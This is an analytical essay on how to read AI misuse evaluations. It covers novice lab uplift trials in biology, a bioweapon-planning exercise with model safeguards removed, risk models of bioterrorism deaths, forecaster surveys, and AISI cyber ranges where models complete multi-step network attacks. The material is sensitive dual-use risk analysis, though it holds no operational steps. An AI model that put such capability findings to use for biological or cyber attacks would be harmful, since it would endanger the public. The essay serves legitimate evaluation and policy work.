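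Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the same method gives 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because it draws on the tasks where the group with access to AI models did better.

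Whether pooling the tasks is an improvement depends on how similar they are. Pooling makes good use of scarce data if a model that helps with cell culture also tends to help with cloning, but otherwise it hides the fact that the models failed at cloning. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

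The researchers also divided four of the tasks into steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of cloning. The steps are not independent, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. Treating each step as a separate coin toss would therefore overstate the evidence, since it would put the chance of such a lopsided result at about 1 in 180,000. The researchers' own analysis accounts for the order of the steps and gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. That is probably the best summary of what the trial found in the models' favour. Getting further is of limited use to someone who never finishes, but it might have led to more successes if the trial had lasted longer.

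### Twelve successes and several denominators

The model group did worse on only one task, molecular cloning, and a later analysis changes what that result seems to mean. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND went through the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

Before cloning by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This can be done entirely on a computer, so models ought to be good at it. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials chose the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. That made it look as though people had failed at the lab work after models had solved the design problem.

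But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose last attempt could have worked.

| People counted | Number | Share who succeeded (12 people) | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|---|
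| Everyone in the model group | 77 | 16% | How often a beginner with access to models completes the task |
| Those who requested any materials | 60 | 20% | How often someone who gets started completes it |
| Those who used the right DNA | 33 | 36% | How often someone succeeds after choosing the right pieces |
| Those who also used the right method | 29 | 41% | How often someone with a workable plan carries it out |

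All four percentages are correct. For a policymaker who wants to know how access to models affects beginners, the relevant figure is 16%, because choosing the wrong DNA is one of the ways beginners fail. The 16% is also the figure to compare with the internet group's 18% (14 of 76), because random assignment made the two whole groups similar but did not do the same for the people in each group who chose the right DNA. For a researcher who wants to know how much of the difficulty lies in manual skill, the relevant figure is 41%.

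Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate for the manual step "could be as high as 41%". It is reasonable to treat this as an upper estimate, because people who worked out the right plan were probably more careful or more able than those who didn't. The other 31 might well have failed the manual step even with the right plan. If all of them had, the rate among the 60 who got started would be 20%.

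The researchers classified people by their last attempt, which also pushes the figure up. Someone who began with a workable plan, failed in the hands-on work and then switched to a wrong plan would not be counted among the 29, even though they had failed at the step in question. Anyone who found the right plan only in the last week had little time to carry it out, which pushes the figure down, but by less. The sample is also small, and 12 of 29 has a 95% interval from about 24% to 61%. Like the other rates in this trial, the figure allows for repeated attempts.

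Still, the reanalysis weakens the popular explanation that the trial's low success rates came from a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. If that had been the only cause, better models would have helped little. But models often gave wrong advice on a problem that needed no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

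If all 60 people who got started had received the right plan, and 41% of them had carried it out, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the group. If the 31 who didn't receive the right plan would have failed even with it, the number would have stayed at 12. The true number is probably between 12 and 25, and only a new trial could narrow it down.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on lack of laboratory experience as a protection. The cell culture result gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group managed a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher.

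### Differences in points and in multiples

Which task benefited most from models depends on whether one compares the rates by difference or by ratio. Among cell culture, virus production and measuring RNA, the gain in percentage points was largest in cell culture (13.6), followed by virus production (6.3) and measuring RNA (3.8). The order reverses for the ratios, which were 1.58 for measuring RNA, 1.54 for virus production and 1.25 for cell culture.

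The absolute difference is the gap between two rates in percentage points, and it gives the number of extra successes. If the cell culture result is right, giving models to 100 beginners would lead about 14 more of them to succeed. The relative difference is the ratio of the rates, and its maximum depends on the starting rate. The internet group in the cell culture test was already at 55%, so no model could have raised the rate by a factor of more than about 1.8. A starting rate of 6.6% could rise fifteenfold.

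Low starting rates also make ratios unstable. If two more people in the model group had finished the core tasks, the risk ratio would have gone from 0.79 to 1.18, changing "21% less likely to succeed" to "18% more likely". The difference in success rates would have moved from −1.4 to 1.2 percentage points, which makes it clearer that very little had changed.

#### Large gains on a computer

Far larger gains appear when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks. The ten people without a science background answered written questions, switching between the two conditions from one question to the next. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, each typically did one long task under one condition. Here are four of the results:

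| Test | Internet only | With models | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| Programming task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

A statement about where models help most needs to specify the measure. Zhang and colleagues single out the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test as the most extreme case, with scores about four times as high, but the ratio was higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the gain in points was largest on a programming task. On another programming task, both groups scored zero, so the difference is zero and the ratio is undefined. A summary that listed only ratios would have to omit that task.

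Long-Form Virology is the exception in the table, plausibly because the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Participants had to interpret the paper but didn't have to find it, and a model might have helped most with finding it.

The study's main result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without. This is an odds ratio, but readers will almost certainly take it for a ratio of success rates. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. The two kinds of ratio are close when rates are low, but the difference between them grows as rates rise. Starting from 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high. Giving both rates, 5% and 17%, is the clearest way to report the result, because readers can then work out whichever comparison they need.

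The two trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain why the gains were so much larger in the computer-based trial. Part of the reason is that bench work requires physical skill as well as the right answer. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps.

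People also failed to get the most out of the models, even on a written test. Novices with models scored 25.3% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Uplift depends on both the person and the model, so it can grow as people learn to use models, even if the models stay the same. It is less clear how much participants would have gained in the laboratory from more practice with models. Those who used models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

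#### A ratio from very small groups

Anthropic's best-known uplift figure comes from a planning exercise. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic reported that people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues write that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter protections.

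The 2.53 is a ratio of average marks, so it does not mean that 2.53 times as many people produced a workable plan. It also does not show how well either group scored. If full marks are 100%, the internet group must have averaged less than 40%, but the two averages could be 10% and 25%, or 35% and 89%. Both groups' plans would be poor in the first case, whereas in the second one group's would be poor and the other's excellent.

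Each group had only 8 to 10 people. Suppose the internet group averaged 30% and individual marks typically differed from that average by 20 points. With nine people, the standard error of the average would be nearly 7 points. Raising or lowering the internet group's average by that amount, with the model group's unchanged, would change the ratio from 2.53 to about 2.1 or 3.3. Uncertainty in the model group's average would widen the range further, so the ratio is too uncertain to report to two decimal places, and even the first means little.

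## From a success rate to a number of incidents

A success rate, whether for models or for people, describes what happens once somebody makes an attempt. Anyone who wants to know how many attacks to expect also needs to know how many people try, how many of them get a model's help, and how much harm a success does:

expected harm per year = people who try × share who use a model and get past its safeguards × success rate × harm per success

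Without the last term, the formula gives the expected number of incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses much the same formula for cyber and biological misuse. It splits an attack into stages and multiplies their probabilities to get the success rate, as in the milestone method. An attack with five stages at 55% each succeeds 5% of the time. If AI opens a second, independent route through one stage, and that route is equally likely to work, the stage's probability rises to 80% and the attack's success rate rises to 7.3%. For biology, the paper assigns no values to the number of attempts or to the harm, which are harder to estimate.

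Take a hypothetical success rate of 5%.

| Hypothetical, at a 5% success rate | 1,000 people try | 10 people try |
|---|---|---|
| All of them use the model | 50 expected successes; at least one is practically certain | 0.5 expected successes; 40% chance of at least one |
| One in five uses it and gets past the safeguards | 10 expected successes; at least one is practically certain | 0.1 expected successes; 10% chance of at least one |

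The 40% is 1 − 0.95^10, which assumes the attempts are independent. If all ten people followed the same instructions, which had a 5% chance of being right, either all ten would succeed or none would. The expected number of successes would still be 0.5, but the chance of at least one success would be only 5%.

The second row counts only successes with the model's help, and some of those people would have succeeded anyway. If the success rate without the model is 4%, 8 of the 200 users would have succeeded unaided, so the model adds 2 successes. The share of users who get past the safeguards is also hard to estimate. This uncertainty matters least for open-weight models, because users can run them with the safeguards removed.

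### Many small attacks, few large ones

Cybercrime has many attackers, each can try many targets, and most successful attacks do modest harm, such as a stolen database or a few days of lost business. Victims notice a good share of the attacks. If better models doubled the success rate, the rise would probably soon appear in incident reports, and forecasters could correct their estimates.

The estimates are still rough, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions. It presents nine models of cyber misuse, each built from the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine, the AI systems available at the time raised the total risk. No single factor explained most of the increase, so an evaluator who tracks only success rates will miss part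 of it. For example, a criminal who attacks ten times as many companies with the same skill does about ten times the damage.

Biological attacks differ on every term. There are few known attempts, nobody knows how many people would like to make one, and a single success could kill millions. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt every two years. A 5% success rate would then mean one success every 40 years on average, and a 10% rate would mean one every 20 years. It could therefore take decades to learn which rate was right.

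### What past attempts can tell us

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) compiles the available counts. One database lists 48 cases of individuals who pursued a biological agent between 1993 and 2024, of whom 10 obtained one. Excluding toxins such as ricin, which can't spread from person to person, leaves 13 of the 48 cases. From 1970 to 2019, biological terrorism killed nine people, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks.

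Few of these people wanted an epidemic. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed past cases for groups that would have pursued a pandemic virus if the technology had been available, and judged one to be a strong candidate and six to be possible ones. The strong candidate, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, was too large to fit Righetti's definition of a "lone wolf", which covers at most five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation.

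The counts are probably too low, perhaps by a lot. Public sources list about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use ricin is above ten a year, more than thirty times as many. Police don't have to report every plot they stop, and people who give up early leave little trace. Databases also tend to record successes more often than failures, so the 10 in 48 probably overstates how often people obtain an agent.

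Developers have some evidence that is not public. According to *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. But asking is weak evidence that someone intends harm, since students, novelists and safety testers ask too.

With so few direct cases, Righetti also looks at other rare crimes, and one of these comparisons contains a large error. His main text gives 32 plots to assassinate a US president per 400 million person-years, but the correct figure is the one in his appendix, one plot per 400 million. About 175 million adults over nearly 80 years makes roughly 14 billion person-years, so 32 plots is one per 430 million. Righetti estimates that 0.03 per million science graduates would attempt an epidemic attack in a given year, which is between the 0.01 he derives from terrorism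 cases and the 0.1 he took from assassinations. The corrected assassination figure is about 0.002, which makes 0.03 look high unless unrecorded plots are as numerous as he suspects.

No deliberate epidemic occurred from 1970 to 2024. By the rule of three, 55 years without one are compatible with an annual risk of up to about 5%, and they hardly help to distinguish between smaller risks. The chance of 55 such years is 92% if the annual risk is 0.15% and 58% if it is 1%, so someone who began with even odds between the two should end at about 62 to 38 in favor of the lower risk. The record is even weaker evidence about current risk than this calculation suggests, because for much of the period nobody could build a virus from its genetic sequence.

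### One chain worked through

Righetti combines these attempt rates with estimates of skill to calculate the annual risk that a lone wolf causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He then repeats the calculation for a scenario with much better AI, in which a trial finds that models raise the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points, and a panel of judges rates the attack plans that people write with models as satisfactory. Mid-2025 models were well short of this. In the Active Site trial, which used an easier set of tasks, the upper end of the interval for the gain was 6.9 points.

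The table gives his central estimates, with the AI scenario's value second where it differs. The last row multiplies the others.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would also manage the practical side | 67% | 26% | 26% |
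| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Expected attacks in 1,000 years | 6, then 12 | 1.6, then 34 | 0.5, then 10 |

Altogether, that makes about 8 attacks per 1,000 years at today's rate and 57 in the AI scenario. Righetti assumes that one release in five would grow into an epidemic, partly because an attacker might choose a virus that doesn't spread well. In his simulations, the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.15% today (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% in the AI scenario (0.15% to 13%).

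A large part of the increase comes from an assumption about motives that no capability test can check. Righetti doubles the attempt rate among people without a PhD, reasoning that more of them would try if they thought they could succeed. Without that doubling, there would be about 34 attacks instead of 57.

Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. With that figure, the simulations give about 2,000 expected deaths a year today and 14,000 in the scenario. These averages depend heavily on the worst cases. Most of the sources he compares imply between 1 and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but only 0.4 to 1.1 million excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

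Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year, rising to 0.6% in the scenario. This supports Righetti's estimates less than it appears to, because the reviewers had read them first. Even so, on some inputs, two reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap.

### What forecasters expect

Other surveys asked for the risk directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The survey asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In a summary of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

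| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most of the experts expected AI to match the best team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 people, before the results of the Active Site trial came out, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, not close to the 1.5% that the earlier answers would suggest. The samples differed, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Still, what experts say they would believe if a model passed a test seems to be a poor guide to what they believe after it has passed.

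The trial shifted opinion a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second time, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These shifts are small compared with the original disagreement, since the middle half of the first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, but respondents had by then seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some of them may have moved towards the group.

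Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. It was 0.3% if 5% of the model group succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. The forecasters therefore thought that a tenfold rise in novices' success would make an outbreak about four times as likely. A less than proportional rise makes sense, because novices are only one source of the risk. The question also covered laboratory accidents, so neither the 0.3% nor the 0.2% is a forecast of terrorism, let alone of terrorism with AI.

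Readers may see the same number used with a different meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of any kind by 2030, which is a total probability over several years.

### How much comfort there is in rare intent

People who think an attack is unlikely, even with better models, mostly argue that few people would try one. Most terrorists want attention for a cause rather than as many deaths as possible, and a bomb is easier. A contagious virus would also infect their own side, which may be why al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists to chemical weapons and anthrax. On this view, a success rate of 5% or even 20% applies to almost nobody. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns, and called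 for analysis of the whole chain from model to harm. The paper predates the models that outscore virologists, so its judgement of what AI can do is dated, but the whole chain still needs to be analysed.

Others reply that intent is rare but not absent, and that one success could be enough. Some doomsday, misanthropic and radical environmentalist groups have discussed disease as a welcome way to reduce the population. People who act alone have fewer friends and allies they would want to spare. A lack of precedent is also weak evidence against an attack. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the 11 September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but later carried it out. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

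The two sides could agree on every number in Righetti's table. An annual risk of 0.15% is about one chance in 670, which most people would call remote, but it amounts to 2,000 expected deaths a year. They differ on whether intent to attack will stay rare as the means improve. If it does, better models raise the risk only by raising the success rate. If easier attacks attract more people, the number of attackers and the success rate rise together, but there is little evidence on whether this happens.

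Incidents can also become more severe without becoming much more frequent. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI helps find more dangerous viruses. The annual risk of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumes that each epidemic would kill four times as many people. A trial that counts how many novices finish a protocol can't detect this increase in severity.

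The sceptics are probably right that an attack in any given year is unlikely, even if success rates rise a good deal, but that doesn't make precautions a waste. Righetti favours targeted safeguards over drastic measures, and points out that preventing even tens of thousands of expected deaths has to be weighed against other public health priorities.

### Experts, novices and volunteers

Some critics of the Active Site trial think novices were the wrong people to test. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a model long before novices do. The worst known cases also involved trained people. Investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. These critics argue that regulators will act too late if they wait for novices to succeed in a trial.

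This combines a claim about timing with a claim about size. The claim about timing is plausible, though the laboratory trials so far have recruited novices and can't confirm it. The claim about size is weaker. Righetti estimates that PhDs account for 6 of the 8 attacks expected per 1,000 years today, but only 6 of the 49 that AI adds in the scenario. PhDs are few and many already have the skill, so models can add less to the risk from them. Even if all 150,000 PhDs could make the virus, their expected number of attacks would be 30, fewer than the 34 by science graduates in the scenario.

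That result depends on how often PhDs would try. Righetti's central estimate is 0.3 attempts per million a year, but his range runs from 0.03 to 3. At 3 per million, the result reverses, because doubling the PhDs' laboratory success would add about 60 attacks in 1,000 years, compared with 43 from everyone else. All successes also count as equally harmful in the table, but skilled attackers might choose or make a deadlier virus.

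The volunteers in the trial had an easier task than novice attackers in some ways. An attacker would have to spend perhaps $10,000 to $100,000 on equipment, get DNA past the suppliers' screening and keep the plan secret. One study that Righetti cites found that 26% of lone attackers revealed specific plans beforehand. But a committed attacker also has a stronger motive than a volunteer and no eight-week deadline.

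Persistence may matter most. From terrorism cases and surveys, Righetti estimates that of the people who put a month into such a project, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. In the survey he draws on, the median chance that a science graduate could make the virus was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining these estimates, he finds that about 85% of the expected successes would come from people who keep going for at least six months. Most attackers would give up by about eight weeks, but the dangerous ones are mainly those who would carry on. Researchers would therefore learn more about them from a longer trial with unusually determined volunteers than from a larger eight-week trial.

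## How quickly a low rate goes out of date

The estimates of expected attacks hold the success rate fixed for a year at a time, which is too long in cybersecurity. Through 2026 AISI ran new models on three of its cyber ranges, and the best results changed within weeks or months.

The Last Ones is weakly defended and has a planted route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security and no planted route. The third, Cooling Tower, is the industrial range.

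| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None | |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | |
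| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72% to 100% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

### Which of these changes are real

The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives p = 0.37, meaning that chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly between two sets of ten runs 37% of the time. The newer version would have needed 9 successes in 10 runs to differ significantly from 3 in 10, and reliably detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% takes more than 40 runs of each version.

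The Cooling Tower results are no clearer. If AISI made ten attempts in April and the two versions were equally capable, all three successes would fall in the same set of ten about 21% of the time. Combining both ranges lowers this to about 7%, so the newer version probably was better, but the evidence is too weak to establish a trend. The three successes on Cooling Tower do show that the model can carry out the attack, which was still uncertain after the April failure.

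There is no such doubt about Zero Energy. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only two attempts, the probability that both failures among the 14 runs would be Sol's by chance is 1 in 91. With twelve attempts, it would be less than one in a million. OpenAI released Sol, which never succeeded, in July and GPT-6.2 Astra, which always did, four months later in November. But Sol was tested at only one budget, and Thesis9 reports AISI's view that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

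The success rates can't separate the two Astra models, since neither failed a completed run. Time and money can. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. (The five hours in the title, at a cost of about $50, is the fastest of the twelve runs.)

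Small counts can also change between reports on the same model. gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* later reported 3 of 10. The difference is statistically negligible, but GPT-5.5 looks slightly weaker than the April version of Mythos Preview with 2 successes and level with it with 3.

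### The conditions in Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. They did so partly by treating the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this approach in its ranges before.

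Several conditions limit what the result means, and they don't all push the same way.

AISI warns that its results don't describe what the public versions will do, because it turned off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk security work and keeps a more permissive version for vetted users.

The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding. The test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

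A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The twelve successes are therefore evidence that the models can move through a network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

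The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users. This gives an attacker fewer ways in, but less to search through. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for what the models can do in this environment, because better prompting or a larger budget could only have revealed more capability. But 100% may not be a floor for success against real companies, because the environment had no defenders and contained an unplanned foothold, both of which made the model's task easier.

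### Why rates on long attacks move so fast

In a long attack, a small change in skill can greatly change the success rate. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and that the steps are independent. At 91% per step it completes 5% of its runs, at 96.3% it completes 30%, and at 98.4% it completes 60%. A gain of about seven percentage points per step would turn a result that most readers would dismiss into one that should worry them.

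Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry a step within a run, so these figures are only a guide. But they suggest why a low success rate on a long attack offers little reassurance about next year. For the same reason, a large rise in the success rate on a range can come from a fairly modest improvement in the underlying skill.

AISI's estimates of time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete, suggest how quickly a low success rate can go out of date. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and that spring Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

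To turn a trend in task length into a trend in success rates, one needs an assumption. A convenient one is that each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success on any given task. A model family that succeeds 5% of the time today would then behave as follows:

| Doubling time | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 5% | 13% | 30% |
| 4.7 months | 5% | 24% | 64% |

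If the odds rise more steeply than this, as they well might on a task with many sequential steps, the 5% figure goes out of date sooner.

### Budgets, models and prices

Three things drive the change, and they work on different schedules.

A larger **token budget** can quickly change a result. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Anyone willing to pay for longer runs could have gained those six steps immediately, without a new model or special skill. The main technical requirement is software that condenses the earlier part of a run so that the model can continue. McFadyen and colleagues mention this software in their account of the long runs.

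A published rate can be out of date on the day it appears if the evaluator's budget was smaller than an attacker's.

**Better models** account for the rest of the rise in steps. With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is a gain of about eight steps in eighteen months, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 gained from a tenfold increase in tokens. By July, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly the whole attack. Later that year, Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

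When prices fall, the same budget buys more attempts, so the chance of at least one success rises even if the success rate per attempt stays the same. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On Irregular's cryptographic challenge, $38 bought ten attempts, which gave a 16% chance of at least one success. If the price fell 13-fold and the success rate per attempt didn't change, $38 would buy 130 attempts and the chance would be 89%.

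The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether prices for hacking fall that fast. It compares open-weight models with older closed ones of similar ability.

| Comparison | Older closed model | Open-weight model | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 per task | $6.12 per task | 4 |
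| Short tasks, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 per task | $0.28 per task | 5 |
| The Last Ones, Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2 | $85 per run | $46 per run | Just under 7 |

The short-task costs cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which are presumably the easier ones. On The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, the price of a run fell by less than half in nearly seven months, much slower than 13-fold a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro could use its full 100 million tokens there for $1.19, but it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was already behind the leaders. So prices seem to have dropped fastest for things that models already did well. All these figures are based on advertised prices, and one pair of models is weak evidence of a trend in long attacks.

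A larger budget can also make up for a weaker model. The security company XBOW found that an agent based on GPT-5.5, when given more time, often matched or beat Mythos Preview at a lower cost. Readers would not have learned this from a low success rate for the cheaper model at a fixed budget.

#### When open-weight models catch up

An ability measured in a closed model later becomes available to people without the developer's safeguards. The AI Security Institute estimates this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from the test ranges, which the institute treats as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

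Extrapolating seven months from April gives November 2026 as the date when an open-weight model could match what Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, but the institute explicitly declines to predict that open-weight models will repeat that spring's unusually large jump. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack and then stalled. It isn't clear from the record whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. If it was the planning ability, a fix might come suddenly.

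### Results that are old when they appear

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the results on 1 December, 18 days after the last run. OpenAI released the model between testing and publication, so the model was still current when readers got the results.

Trials with people can't move at that speed. Active Site ran its laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, using models from that spring, and published the paper in February 2026. The models were about nine or ten months old by then, and more than a year and a half old by December 2026. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because laboratory work and analysis take months. In cybersecurity, if the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would nearly quadruple in nine months.

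The cyber trend shouldn't be applied to biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% a year later. This is a much smaller gain than on AISI's ranges, though errors in the answer key may be holding the newer scores down. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed also expected little change if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026.

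However, the 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that held participants back. The trial's 5.2% success rate is best read as what novices achieved with mid-2025 models. Nobody will know how much the rate has changed since then until someone repeats the trial, and such trials are so slow that the new result will also be about older models.

### Does the rise come from the ranges?

There is good reason to suspect that the models have become better at AISI's ranges rather than at hacking. The Last Ones had a planted route and no defenders. Zero Energy had a flaw its builders had not intended. Three networks are also a very small sample of the world's networks, however many runs a model makes on each.

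GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included some of the older ones. Either way, someone who had seen only the first score would have badly overestimated how well the model handles flaws that are new to it.

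The findings on stealth also suggest that a range without defenders could make progress against well-defended companies look faster than it is. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Irregular measured a rise in average success on its vulnerability tasks from 85% to 100%, but almost no change in evasion, from 51% to 52%. Success on a range without defenders depends on the skill that improved and doesn't require evasion.

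The objection is weaker for Zero Energy, despite the configuration mistake. Nobody had planted a route, and AISI had never used the range before, so the models are very unlikely to have learned its particular solution. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the misplaced access was not enough by itself for a model to succeed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in real software, although not in fully hardened targets.

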